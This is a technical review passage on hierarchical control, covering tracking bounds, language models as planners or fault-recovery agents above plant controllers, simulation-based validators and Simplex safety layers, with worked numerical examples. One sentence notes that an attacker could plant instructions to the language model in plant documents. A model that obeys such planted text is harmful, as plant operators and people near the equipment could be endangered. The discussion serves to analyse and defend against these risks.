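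Girard and Pappas (2006), in *Hierarchical Control using Approximate Simulation Relations*, obtain such a limit by designing the controller for a simple model and transferring it to the complex system. The transfer uses an *interface*, a rule that converts commands for the simple model into commands for the real system. The proof uses a *simulation function* V, which is never smaller than the distance between the real output y₁ and the simple model's output y₂. V must also shrink whenever it exceeds a level γ(‖u₂‖), which depends on the size of the simple model's input u₂. It follows that

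‖y₁(t) − y₂(t)‖ ≤ max[ V(0), γ(max ‖u₂‖) ]

where V(0) is the value of V at the start. If the robot starts on its path, the largest command that the planner may give determines how far it can stray.

Suppose the planned position moves at up to 0.6 m/s. The interface passes that position to the robot as a setpoint, and the robot moves towards it at a speed of a times the remaining distance e, with a = 2 per second. The distance then satisfies

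de/dt ≤ 0.6 − 2e

so it shrinks whenever it is above 0.30 m. V is the distance itself, and a robot that starts on the path never strays more than 0.30 m from its planned position.

*Approximate hierarchies of linear control systems* (Girard and Pappas, 2007) also shows how to calculate the simulation function, the interface and a suitable simple model for linear systems. *Robust Approximate Simulation for Hierarchical Control of Linear Systems under Disturbances* (2020) addresses external disturbances, which the standard theory leaves out. In the example, a sloping floor that pushes the robot sideways at 0.1 m/s would raise the limit to (0.6 + 0.1)/2 = 0.35 m.

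### Enlarging the obstacles

*FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) combines a bound of this kind with a fast path planner. The bound covers external disturbances and the differences between the simple and detailed models. It holds for every path the planner might produce, so the demanding calculation of the bound is separate from the planning. While the robot moves, the planner uses only the simple model and plans as if every obstacle were larger by the bound.

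For a robot with a radius of 0.25 m and the example's bound of 0.30 m, the planner keeps the planned position of the robot's centre at least 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55 m from every wall. A corridor must therefore be at least 2 × 0.55 = 1.10 m wide. In a corridor 1.20 m wide, the planner can place the path within a strip 0.10 m wide.

Now suppose wear makes the robot respond more slowly, and a falls from 2 to 1.5 per second. The bound on how far the robot may stray rises to 0.6/1.5 = 0.40 m, so it needs a corridor 2 × (0.25 + 0.40) = 1.30 m wide. The 1.20 m corridor is no longer safe, but the planner's map is unchanged, so the planner still sends the robot through.

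An ordinary report of success would not show this, because the bound describes the worst case and the worn robot may complete many trips without touching a wall. The controller would have to report both the robot's arrival and its largest measured distance from the planned position. With that information, the designer could close the corridor to the robot or slow the robot down. At 0.525 m/s the bound is 0.35 m, which is just small enough for the corridor.

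The bound can also be too cautious. It is the same in all directions, but on a straight stretch the lag puts this robot behind its planned position, not to one side. A planner that enlarges every wall by 0.40 m may therefore report that no route exists when the robot could pass safely. Bacchus and Yang's analysis excludes this by assuming that every concrete solution has an abstract version, which they call the *upward-solution property*. The assumption is safe when the abstract model only ignores details, but enlarging obstacles adds a restriction that can violate it. *Approximate Simulation-based Hierarchical Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) has a continuous counterpart called the *m-relation*, which requires the simple model to reproduce every movement the real system can make in the region of interest.

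The longer *FaSTrack* (2021) paper supports FaSTrack with three numerical simulations of a car and two quadrotors, each with a different kind of planner. The paper leaves open how to tell in advance whether the calculation of the bound will converge for a given pair of models. It also leaves to future work the effects of sensor errors and how to update the bound during operation, which a robot would need as its parts wear.

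### One problem split into planning and tracking

Tracking bounds assume that the designer has already separated the planner from the controller. Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024), in *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, start from the undivided problem and derive the layers from it. The problem is to find a control policy u for which

- the robot's movement satisfies the task φ, a statement in formal logic
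- ẋ = f(x, u), meaning that the state x obeys the laws of motion
- x and u always stay within their safe limits

In one example, a small wheeled robot moves in a square two units across. It must visit a circle at the centre, then go to the upper right corner.

Matni and colleagues give each layer its own copy of the robot's movement. The decision layer has s, a sequence of cells on a 14 × 14 grid. The planning layer has r, a smooth reference path, and the control layer has the actual movement x. As long as r must stay in the cells of s and x must equal r, the problem is the same as before. To separate the layers, they relax these constraints, which leaves three smaller problems:

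1. Decision: find a sequence of cells s that satisfies φ.
2. Planning: minimise Σ C(r, u_ff), the cost of the path and its planned commands, subject to a simplified model and with r inside the cells, less a safety margin.
3. Tracking: minimise ∫ (‖x − r‖² + ‖u_fb‖²) dt, the deviation from the path plus the effort of correcting it, subject to the real laws of motion.

The command to the motors is u_ff + u_fb, the planned command plus the correction. MPC can solve the second problem, and the third leads to ordinary feedback control. The familiar layers therefore follow from how Matni and colleagues relaxed the original problem, although they stress that other relaxations are possible.

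The relaxed decision problem treats every sequence of cells as achievable, so it assumes the downward refinement property without checking it. The relaxed planning model ignores the robot's heading and may produce a path with sharp sideways turns, which the real robot cannot follow exactly, so the planner must leave a margin for tracking error. Matni and colleagues assume an error of at most 0.05 units, while each cell extends only 0.071 units from its centre. If the robot has to stay inside a cell, its planned path can deviate from the centre by at most 0.021 units.

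Solving the tracking problem minimizes the error but doesn't bound it, so it can't guarantee that margin. The bound has to come from a separate proof, such as one based on a simulation function. Another approach adds a penalty to the planning problem for paths that are hard to track, which makes large errors less likely but doesn't rule them out.

One theorem in the paper states how fast the controller must be. Suppose the planning layer issues velocities that let the clearance from an obstacle shrink by at most a fraction α of itself per second. If the controller removes velocity errors at a rate λ, the robot stays clear of the obstacle provided that λ > α and

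initial clearance ≥ M/(λ − α) · initial velocity error

where M is a constant of the controller. Suppose M = 1, α = 1 per second and the initial velocity error is 0.4 m/s. A controller with λ = 5 needs 0.10 m of clearance. If it slows to λ = 2, it needs 0.40 m, and at λ = 1 or below the theorem no longer applies. Time-scale separation in plants is a rule of thumb about interacting loops, whereas here the required clearance grows continuously as the two rates approach each other.

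The theorem requires the lower layer to track commands well, but it doesn't require details of the robot itself. Researchers used the same formula for safe velocities on a drone and a four-legged robot, and both avoided obstacles. The four-legged robot moved less cautiously when the planning layer's model included the robot's heading, because that model described its motion better.

An experiment with another four-legged robot suggests that safety constraints belong in both layers. The robot had to step precisely from stone to stone. With the constraint in both the planner and the controller, it made 140 steps without missing a stone. It missed five times with the constraint only in the controller and six times with it only in the planner. The difference comes from only a few misses, about 4% of steps in each case if those runs were equally long.

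Matni and colleagues leave modelling errors and disturbances out of their derivation and name robustness as an open problem. They also have no quantitative method for deciding how many layers a system should have or what the layers should exchange.

### A language model as the planner

A tracking bound limits how far the robot can stray from a path, regardless of what produced the path. In the corridor example, the path has to start at the robot's position, require a speed of no more than 0.6 m/s and avoid the enlarged obstacles. An ordinary program can check these conditions before the robot moves. If a language model's path passes, the robot will stay within 0.30 m of it, even if the path leads to the wrong ward.

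Delay makes the condition about the starting point hard to meet. If the model takes 3 seconds to answer and the robot keeps moving at 0.6 m/s, a path planned from the robot's old position starts 1.8 m behind it. V(0) is then 1.8 m, and the bound of 0.30 m doesn't apply at first. The controller would also command 2 × 1.8 = 3.6 m/s to close the gap, which may be more than the motors can deliver. If the delay is constant, the planner could start the path where the robot will be when the answer arrives. If the delay varies, it is safer to have the language model name only a destination and a conventional planner calculate the path from the robot's current position.

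*Large Language Models in the Loop* treats this kind of problem more generally. In the survey's model, the language model occasionally sends parameters θ, such as setpoints or limits, to a fast controller that keeps using them until new ones arrive. If θ* is the ideal choice, then

θ = θ* + δ, with P(‖δ‖ > ε) ≤ β(ε)

where δ is the language model's error and β(ε) limits the probability that the error exceeds ε. Suppose the fast loop is *input-to-state stable*, which means that a bounded disturbance can push it only a bounded distance from its target. If the controller's output also changes in proportion to θ at most, a small δ has a small effect. The whole system should then remain stable, within a range that grows with the language model's error and the time between its answers. The survey calls this a design template and not a theorem, because each system has to satisfy the assumptions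 in its own way.

The template lets engineers reuse methods designed for controllers that communicate over unreliable networks. The last column shows the comparison for the robot, assuming a new answer every 5 seconds.

| Behaviour of the language model | Treatment in control theory | Effect on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Slow answer | Delay | The information behind a command is 3 seconds old when the command takes effect and 8 seconds old when the next one replaces it |
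| Failed call | Lost message; the last command stays in force | After one failure, the information can be 13 seconds old |
| Answer in tokens | Rounding to a fixed set of values | Coordinates rounded to 0.1 m are up to 0.05 m off |
| Plausible but wrong answer | Bounded disturbance | A destination in the wrong ward has no useful bound |

The methods for delay, lost messages and rounding transfer fairly well, but the treatment of wrong answers is the weak point. According to the survey, no one can yet reliably bound δ, and a language model's stated probabilities don't reveal its error rate because it can give a wrong answer a high probability. The assumption that an error's effect is proportional to its size also fails when the answer is a choice between options. For example, "corridor A" and "corridor B" differ by one letter but send the robot along different routes.

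Even a known limit on the probability of error would be weaker than a tracking bound. If each answer independently had a 1% chance of exceeding the permitted error, a robot would have a 63% chance of receiving at least one such answer in 100. At one answer every 5 seconds, 100 answers would take just over eight minutes.

The language model's role determines how much of the classical guarantee remains. The survey finds the strongest guarantees where the model works only at design time, for example by writing controller code that engineers verify before use. If the model adjusts setpoints during operation, the inner loop can remain stable. If the model issues the movement commands itself, as a VLA does, the evidence for safety is mostly empirical. The literature the survey covers contains almost no formal stability analyses of systems with a language model in the loop.

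Two of the systems it describes directly address plans that the lower layer cannot carry out. In LLM+P, the language model only translates the problem into a formal description, and a classical planner solves it. A program can then check preconditions against a fixed model again, although the translation may be wrong. In SayCan, a learned function estimates whether the robot can perform each proposed skill in its current situation and blocks those it can't. This estimate supplies the start set that Hu and colleagues' loop lacks, but only for the next step. SayCan would allow "Collect the trolley" even if the only route in the plan led through the 0.80 m doorway.

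When the language model writes the whole plan, Bacchus and Yang's check has no fixed list of preconditions to examine. An external tool can instead test each plan and return a counterexample if it fails, repeating this until a plan passes. The survey reports that such loops often run out of attempts before they produce a valid plan. A designer can still estimate p from sample tasks, but the estimate applies only to the model version, instructions and kinds of task in the sample.

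## Putting a language model above plant controls

In most designs for process plants, a language model takes over part of the operator's job and leaves the valves to conventional controllers. During a fault, operators read alarms, procedures and piping diagrams, then decide how to bring the plant to a safe mode without shutting it down. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, argue that a language model can help because the knowledge operators need is scattered across documents in many formats. They consider it unsuitable as a direct controller because it may invent component names or ignore actuator limits. In their design, the model can only make proposals, and an external program checks each one before it reaches the plant.

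### Propose, validate, retry

The model may have to interpret a fault, choose a route back to normal operation, select setpoints or call machine functions. In all of these roles the cycle is the same:

1. Software builds a prompt p = Φ(x, f, R, h) from the plant's state x, the detected fault f, relevant plant knowledge R and the reasons h for earlier rejections.
2. The language model proposes an action, a ~ π(a | p).
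3. A validator tests the action against a model of the plant and accepts or rejects it.
4. After an acceptance, the conventional controllers carry out the action. After a rejection, the software adds the reason to h and returns to step 1. When the attempts run out, a fallback controller takes over, which is a simple program that engineers have prepared in advance.

The validator has to suit the task. If the model chooses among operating modes, a symbolic check can confirm that the equipment it names exists and that the plant can move from its present mode to the chosen one. This takes almost no time, so the model can make many attempts. But a symbolic check would accept a reactor setpoint of 70 °C on a day when full cooling can only bring the reactor down to 74 °C. To reject that setpoint, the validator has to simulate the plant's response, which takes longer and leaves time for fewer attempts.

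Vyas and colleagues also advise against using a language model when a table of rules already covers the problem, when the plant must react within milliseconds, or when there are so few possible faults that an ordinary program can handle them all.

### The 2025 framework

*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) describes an earlier version with five parts. A monitoring agent compares measurements with the limits of the current operating mode and calls an action agent when a measurement is out of range. The action agent plans a response, either a series of mode changes or new control settings. A *digital twin*, a simulation of a particular plant, tests the response. A validation agent checks the result, and if it rejects the response, a reprompting agent rewrites the instructions to point out what went wrong. If no response passes within the allowed number of attempts,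 a conservative policy or a human operator takes over.

The researchers tested planning and control separately, and neither test included that handover. When it reached the limit, the program kept the last route in the planning test and applied the best available setting in the control test.

The planning test used randomly generated networks of operating modes, with no physical process. The researchers generated 20 networks for each of ten sizes, from 4 to 25 modes, and asked a model for a route from a faulty mode to the normal one, with up to five retries. GPT-4o's first route was valid on 80% to 100% of the networks, depending on network size, and GPT-4o-mini's on 70% to 100%. With retries, both reportedly reached 100% at every size, in less than five seconds on average. A small Llama model with 3 billion parameters found a valid first route on only 25% of networks with 12 or more modes,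 and retries raised this to between 30% and 45%. On retries, models often repeated a route they had been told to avoid.

The 100% figure is doubtful for the smallest networks. A quarter of GPT-4o-mini's first routes through them were invalid, yet the reported average is zero retries. That average covers only solved networks, so some may have remained unsolved. A standard graph search would find the shortest route through any of these networks almost instantly, so the test shows how well a model follows transition rules but doesn't justify using a language model for this task.

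In the control test, the model had to keep the average temperature of two small laboratory heaters at a target while a fan cooled one of them. It set the power of each heater for 30 seconds at a time, so it replaced the PID controller rather than supervising it. On the real heaters, GPT-3.5's average error was 35% larger than the PID controller's. On simulated heaters, its error was 2.9 times the PID controller's, the lowest of the five language models tested. The highest, from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, was ten times the PID controller's. Vyas and Mercangöz describe the performance as similar to PID control, which fits the hardware result better than the simulated ones. They report a single figure for each configuration, so the variation between runs is unknown.

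Delay was a larger problem on the hardware than in simulation, where the researchers paused the heaters while the model worked. Each decision took 34 seconds on average and up to 73, but the setting was meant to apply for only 30 seconds. The real heaters kept changing temperature in the meantime, so the model worked from old readings and needed more retries.

The language model was also poor at physics. In one comparison, the heat equations gave a temperature rise of 0.53 °C between 3 and 30 seconds, while the model predicted 3.74 °C. Some of its calculations left out heat losses, and others covered the whole interval in a single step.

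### The 2026 system with a plant ontology

*From Detection to Action*, from the same group and colleagues in Hamburg, returns the fast loops to conventional control and gives the language model better information. Its main addition is an *ontology*, a formal vocabulary for equipment, functions, operating modes, faults and the relations among them. Engineers fill it with one plant's data to make a knowledge graph. When a pump degrades, a query can follow the links from the pump to the functions it performs, the modes that depend on it and the valves that open a bypass. The prompt then contains these connected facts instead of separate passages from manuals.

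Conventional software detects the fault and reports its location to the language-model agents. The planning agent chooses a route through the operating modes, and the action agent chooses the equipment to switch on or the setpoints to change. A simulation runs the proposal, and ordinary code checks the result for broken limits, slow recovery and excessive actuator movement. In the heater test, language-model agents had also validated the proposals.

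The researchers tested the system only in simulation, on two plants. One was a copy of a laboratory mixing rig with four tanks and two pumps. The other was a stirred reactor with PID loops for feed flow, liquid level and temperature. They ran each model ten times per fault. They counted a reactor run as a failure if the system reached its limit of five retries, even if the fallback then kept the plant running.

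| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing: pump failure, clogging or leak | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Mixing: degraded pump | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Mixing: faulty sensor | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Reactor: fouled cooling surfaces | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Reactor: degraded pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

*From Detection to Action* gives totals of 60 out of 60 and 51 out of 60 for the mixing plant, which apparently include ten runs without a fault. Ten successes in ten runs are also weak evidence of reliability, since a system that fails 26% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all ten.

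A complete run averaged 33 to 41 seconds in the mixing plant and 43 to 52 seconds in the reactor. A single call to the language model took two or three seconds. Retrieving facts, simulating, checking and retrying took up most of the rest. A run this long is fast enough for a supervisor that acts once an hour, but far too slow for an emergency that develops in seconds.

GPT-4o-mini's failures in the mixing plant came from different layers. With the degraded pump, the planning agent had already chosen a mode that allowed for the fault, but the action agent reconsidered the fault and switched on the main pump as well. The action agent made 184 activations, 71 of them wrong, but never left out a necessary one. The researchers suggest restricting it to the equipment that the chosen route permits, and an ordinary program can enforce that restriction. With the faulty sensor, the planning agent sometimes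 chose the bypass when the normal route was still usable, and the action agent carried out the wrong plan without error.

Retries were better at correcting slips than misunderstandings. With the cooling valve stuck, GPT-4o-mini's first proposal passed in four of ten runs, and in the other six it used up its retries without finding an acceptable setpoint. GPT-4.1-mini always succeeded on the same fault, after about two retries on average. Both are small models from 2024 and 2025, and a newer one might make fewer of these errors.

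In the fouling test, the temperature loop compensated as in the running example until the coolant valve neared its limit and the reactor passed its normal safety threshold. The language model then proposed a lower feed rate, which reduced both the heat of reaction and production. This was sensible, but a conventional program could also reduce the feed when the valve saturates. The results include no comparison between the agents and such a program, so they can't show whether the language model improved on it.

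### Manager and operator agents

Factories that assemble products from separate workpieces need less continuous control and more coordination among machines. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, Xia (2026) arranges language-model agents in two levels above a laboratory production line. A manager agent turns a request in ordinary language into a sequence of *skills*, such as transporting a workpiece between modules. Each module has an operator agent that breaks a skill into single functions, such as moving a robot arm.

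The split resembles the one between the planning and action agents in the fault-recovery system. In Xia's production system, however, the digital twin describes the machines' current state and provides the functions an agent can call, but doesn't simulate a plan before the machines carry it out. A person watches the experiments instead. In the first version, built on a model from 2022, the real laboratory equipment successfully carried out the plans for 88% of 50 requests.

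A plan made in advance cannot respond to an unexpected event, so the next version lets the agents read a running log of events and choose one command at a time. Xia tested their choices on 100 cases, of which about 32 were exceptions such as missing parts or failed sensors. GPT-4o chose the reference command in every routine case but in only 41% of the exceptions. When a conveyor failed to move, for example, one model tried to run it backwards to clear a possible jam, although the correct response was to alert the supervisor.

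Training on examples of events and correct commands raised GPT-4o's score to 100% on both kinds of case. The same training raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on exceptions from 3% to 91% but lowered a Mistral model's from 19% to 9%. Xia cautions that such training changes a model's behaviour on all inputs and is desirable only when engineers know what inputs to expect.

That condition is awkward because exceptions are the main reason to use a language model here. Xia acknowledges that conventional control is more efficient and reliable for simple, repetitive work. The training examples can prepare a model for exceptions that someone has anticipated, but a factory could often write ordinary rules for those.

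### What passing a simulation proves

A simulation makes a proposal safe only if it predicts the plant's response well enough. Suppose the reaction in the running example produces 100 kW at full feed, in proportion to the feed rate. With the coolant valve fully open, the cooling removes k kilowatts for each degree between the reactor and the cooling water, which is at 20 °C. If Q is the heat produced, the temperature settles at

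T = 20 + Q/k

When the cooling surfaces are clean, k = 2. Fouling has reduced it to 1.6 according to the plant's records, but the true value is 1.2. The language model reads the records and proposes cutting the feed to 95%. The proposal passes a simulation that also uses k = 1.6 and predicts 20 + 95/1.6 = 79.4 °C. The real reactor's temperature rises toward 20 + 95/1.2 = 99.2 °C, and only the independent trip at 95 °C stops it.

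If the language model had misread the records and proposed full feed, the simulation would have predicted 82.5 °C and rejected the proposal. Like any checker, the simulation catches the language model's own errors but misses those that come from a source they share. In *From Detection to Action*, that source is the digital twin. It contains the simulation, and software copies its data and models into the knowledge graph that informs the language model. A wrong equation or limit in the twin can therefore affect both the proposal and the simulation that tests it.

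The checking was even less independent in the 2025 heater experiment. The language model was prompted to predict the temperatures its own settings would produce. The description of the experiment mentions no separate simulation to check each proposal, and the digital twin was used in place of the heaters.

Retries increase the risk from an imperfect simulation. Suppose a fault is so difficult that 90% of the proposals are unsafe, and the simulation accepts all safe proposals but also 10% of the unsafe ones. With one attempt, the probability that an unsafe action reaches the plant is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. With five retries, if the proposals are independent, it is

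0.09 · (1 − 0.81⁶) / 0.19 = 34%

The chance of a safe recovery also rises, from 10% to 38%, but almost half of the accepted proposals are unsafe. In practice the attempts are not independent, because each rejection identifies the limit that was broken. This feedback helps the model find a proposal that passes the simulation, whether or not the plant would respond as predicted. Vyas and colleagues recommend stopping when the same kind of failure recurs instead of after a fixed number of attempts, and say that this saves time without weakening safety. When the simulation is imperfect, the total number of attempts also affects safety.

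The tests of the fault-recovery system could not reveal this problem because the plants were also simulated, presumably with much the same equations as the twin. The success rates show how often a model can find a recovery that works in simulation. The researchers say they assumed the twin was representative, and that sensor noise, wear or unmodelled behaviour would require a validator that allows for uncertainty.

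For the reactor, such a validator might test every value of k from 1.2 to 1.6. The largest feed that keeps the temperature at or below 80 °C throughout that range is 72%, so allowing for the uncertainty reduces production by nearly a quarter from the original proposal. The test also works only if the range includes the true value of k.

Another precaution is to compare the predicted and measured temperatures after the action begins. If the reactor passes 82.5 °C, the highest temperature possible at full feed according to the records, something in the records must be wrong. The supervisor can then cut the feed further or hand over to the fallback without knowing the cause. Vyas and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring for actions that unfold slowly, though here it depends on an accurate thermometer.

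Neither precaution solves the problem of testing recoveries from unanticipated faults, even though the main argument for using a language model is that it might recover from them. The researchers acknowledge that the digital twin can test a proposal only against faults someone has already modelled. If a fault is new, the twin would test the recovery on a simulated plant that lacks the fault or has a different one.

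### Official guidance and use in industry

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) published guidance covering these uses on 3 December 2025, together with seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Europe and New Zealand. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers the computers and networks that run physical equipment. The risks it lists include process models that drift over time and the bypassing of safety processes. The fouled reactor is an example of drift, because its simulation was accurate when the surfaces were clean but gradually became wrong.

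*CISA and Five Allies Tell You Not to Put LLMs in Safety-Critical* (2026), a short second-hand summary by Secure IoT Office, reports that the guidance warns against "LLM-first" approaches to safety-critical decisions. It also reports that the guidance distinguishes acceptable uses of AI by layer of the Purdue model, a standard division of industrial networks from physical equipment up to business systems. The summary's title goes further than the warning it describes.

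Fault recovery is a borderline case under this warning, because cutting the feed to save a batch is an operating decision, but cutting it to keep the reactor below its limit is also a safety decision. On a cautious reading, a language model could propose the cut as long as it cannot change the trip's limit or delay the shutdown. Vyas and colleagues similarly keep the model subordinate to the plant's existing interlocks and safety systems.

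None of the systems described here has documented results from an operating plant. The heaters and the production line were laboratory equipment, and the fault-recovery tests ran in simulation. Vyas and Mercangöz expect language models to begin as advisers that recommend actions to operators. Xia regards the production agents as assistants and keeps people responsible for the final decisions. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* reviews manufacturing more widely and concludes that controllers consisting only of language models have not yet matched conventional ones where timing and safety requirements are strict, though it does not rule out that they could.

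Much of the remaining work is ordinary engineering. Vyas and colleagues expect the knowledge graph to be the largest cost, because engineers must collect the plant's diagrams, limits and interlock lists, and people must review anything that software extracts from safety-critical documents. An attacker could also alter an entry in the plant's text to include instructions to the language model. A model run on the plant's own computers avoids network delays and keeps process data private, but is usually less capable.

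The language model's behavior may change when its provider updates it. Vyas and colleagues advise plants to keep the model version fixed, log every proposal with its context and the validator's decision, and replay a set of recorded faults before accepting an update. The new version passes if the validator accepts its actions, even if its wording differs. Replaying faults through the same simulation can show whether the language model has become worse, but not whether the simulation still matches the plant.

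## Containing errors with an independent safety layer

The trip stopped the fouled reactor because it measured the temperature itself and did not use the misleading records that the other layers relied on. A *safety layer* is a separate mechanism like this that overrides the other layers when the system approaches a limit. It limits the harm from their bad decisions but does not improve the decisions themselves, and it works only if it acts early enough and the original fault has not disabled it too.

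### Two controllers and a monitor

The best-known general design for a safety layer is the *Simplex architecture*. Lui Sha pioneered it, and engineers first used it to test complex new controllers on critical equipment. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its parts:

- a *high-performance controller*, often a neural network, which normally runs the system and comes with no guarantee
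- a *fallback controller*, simple enough to analyse, which may do no more than slow the system down or stop it
- a *monitor*, which decides which of the two controls the actuators

The guarantee rests on the fallback and the monitor, so engineers can retrain or replace the neural network without proving anything about it.

Those two parts need protection from the network's software as well as from its decisions. Nesti and colleagues run the network in one virtual machine and everything critical in another, with a small program that keeps them apart. Only the critical side can move the motors, and its monitor also checks for late answers. One of their test systems, a motor-driven arm that balances a pole, needs a new command every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest measured cycle took 3.98 milliseconds.

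### The last safe moment to switch

The monitor has to switch while the fallback can still succeed. Let R be the set of *recoverable states*, those from which the fallback can keep the system within its limits if it takes over at once. Let F(x, u) be the state at the next check if the high-performance controller applies action u in state x. The rule is then

apply u if F(x, u) is in R; otherwise switch to the fallback

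If the system starts in R, every action the monitor allows keeps it in R. When a proposed action would take it out of R, the system is still in R, so the fallback can take over in time. This holds however the controller chose u, provided the prediction F is accurate and the fallback works as designed.

A state can be within the limits and still not be recoverable. The reactor vessel can withstand 110 °C. Suppose the temperature can rise by up to 2 °C per minute and the trip needs 5 minutes to stop the rise. The trip has its own thermometer, a cruder one than the control loop's, which may read 2 °C low. The highest safe reading at which to trip is then

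110 − 2 × 5 − 2 = 98 °C

The trip in the example acts at 95 °C, so the reactor peaks at 107 °C in the worst case. A trip at 105 °C would still act below the limit, but the reactor could reach 117 °C. The calculation also assumes continuous temperature readings. With one reading a minute, the temperature could rise another 2 °C between readings, so the trip would have to act by 96 °C.

A slow fallback narrows the range in which the other layers can operate. If the shutdown took 10 minutes, the trip would have to act at 88 °C, only 3 °C above the supervisor's setpoint of 85 °C. A fluctuation of 1.5 °C and a thermometer reading 2 °C too high would together then cause a needless shutdown.

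A monitor that also measured the rate of rise could sometimes wait longer. At 0.5 °C per minute, the same formula gives 105.5 °C. Waiting that long would be risky here because the reaction gives off heat faster as it gets hotter, so the temperature may start rising faster before the shutdown takes effect.

### Returning control

After a shutdown, an operator usually decides when to restart the plant, but a robot's monitor often has to return control to the high-performance controller automatically. If it did so at the same boundary that triggered the switch, a faulty controller could immediately push the robot back over that boundary, and control would switch rapidly between the two controllers. Switching back and forth can make a system unstable even when each controller is stable on its own.

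One solution is to return control to the neural network only when the system is well inside the recoverable set. For the balanced pole, Nesti and colleagues calculate a danger index, xᵀPx, where x contains the angles and speeds and P is a fixed matrix. The index is 0 when the pole is upright and at rest, and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set. The monitor switches to the fallback when the index reaches 1 and back to the neural network when it falls to 0.1. In one test, a push led the neural network to drive the pole towards instability, and the fallback recovered it.

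This monitor uses the present state rather than the predicted one, so strictly speaking it has no guarantee. Nesti and colleagues accept this because their estimate of the recoverable set is deliberately cautious. They sampled states at the edge of that set in simulation, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and found none from which the fallback failed.

Another solution is a *dwell time*, a minimum period for which the fallback stays in control. Designers can also avoid a hard switch by blending the two commands, giving the fallback more weight near the limit. Blending makes movement smoother but is harder to prove safe, because two safe commands can combine into an unsafe one. For example, if one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, the blended command can steer straight into the post.

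### A learned controller on a delivery robot

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, measured both the protection a safety layer provides and its drawbacks. Their simulated delivery robot had to stay within 1 m of its path. The high-performance controller was trained by reinforcement learning on recordings of conventional controllers, and the researchers made a second, worse version by stopping the training early. The fallback was a standard path-following rule limited to 0.5 m/s.

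To find the recoverable states, they simulated the fallback from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each. Within the region where the robot always recovered, it strayed at most 0.681 m. It could move another 0.05 m between checks, so they lowered the permitted deviation to 0.631 m. The slowest recovery took 12.45 seconds, and they used this as the dwell time. The table gives the results on a track with sharp corners, with 30 runs for each controller.

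| Controller | Average speed | Largest distance from the path |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | 0.490 m/s | 0.539 m |
| Trained controller alone | 0.730 m/s | 1.375 m |
| Trained controller with Simplex | 0.492 m/s | 0.708 m |
| Badly trained controller alone | 0.805 m/s | 2.753 m |
| Badly trained controller with Simplex | 0.500 m/s | 0.936 m |

Simplex kept both learned controllers within 1 m but removed almost all of their extra speed. On this track, a designer would have done as well with the fallback alone, which was nearly as fast and stayed closer to the path. Part of the reason is the long dwell time of 12.45 seconds, in which the robot covers 6.2 m at 0.5 m/s. The straight stretches between corners were only 7.5 or 10 m long. On a gently curved track, the trained controller rarely if ever needed the fallback, and the combined system was 9% faster than the fallback alone.

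The largest deviation, 0.936 m, is also well above the 0.681 m the simulations predicted. Jäger and colleagues attribute the difference to the sharp corners, which their random paths did not include. The robot stayed within the limit, although the analysis had not shown that it would.

A year later, in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) replaced the sampled states with a mathematical bound that covers every state in a region. They calculated a separate recoverable set for each range of path curvature, and the monitor combined the sets that applied to the path ahead. It could therefore switch to a fallback later than it could with a single set for all curves. The calculation took about 100 minutes per fallback on a laptop, but each decision on the robot took 0.028 milliseconds on average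 and 4.13 milliseconds at most, within the 50-millisecond control cycle.

The bound was only as good as the equations behind it, which left out wheel slip and delays in the motors. In 4,000 simulated runs with the same equations, predicting one cycle ahead always kept the robot within 1 m. On the real robot it did not. The researchers deliberately reversed the high-performance controller's steering on circular tracks, using two fallbacks separately and together on three curvatures. These are the combined results:

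| How far ahead the monitor predicted | Interventions by the fallback | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds (1 cycle) | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 seconds (5 cycles) | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 seconds (10 cycles) | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 seconds (15 cycles) | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

Predicting further ahead makes the monitor switch earlier, which compensates for the missing physics. The researchers found this margin by trial, and the proof does not cover it. All three violations at 0.5 seconds happened when both fallbacks were available. Jäger and colleagues attribute them to switching directly to the faster fallback, which has the smaller recoverable set.

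The robot then followed an urban test route with a horizon of 0.6 seconds, controlled by a neural network that had learned by imitating a human driver. In three runs it strayed at most 0.41 m, and the fallback intervened about once per run, usually for a second or less. The safety layer interfered little with this network because the network drove well, so these runs are a much weaker test of safety than the reversed steering.

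### Needless braking and shared inputs

A safety layer that intervenes too often can make a system useless, which tempts its operators to switch it off. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, studied this problem in a driving simulator. An earlier version of their safety layer uses LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and a geometric method instead of a neural network. The method is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

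y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the method. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 m, it detects anything taller than 0.5 m within 30 m. If the car can brake at 6 m/s² and reacts instantly, it can stop in that distance from speeds up to √(2 × 6 × 30) = 19 m/s, or 68 km/h. At higher speeds the car may already be in an unrecoverable state when it detects the obstacle.

Bansal and colleagues made a learned driver fail to detect a stationary obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the learned driver alone hit it in all ten runs, and adding the safety layer prevented every collision. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the learned driver alone finished the route in all ten runs. With the earlier safety layer, it finished only one run, because that layer could not distinguish between the lanes and made an emergency stop.

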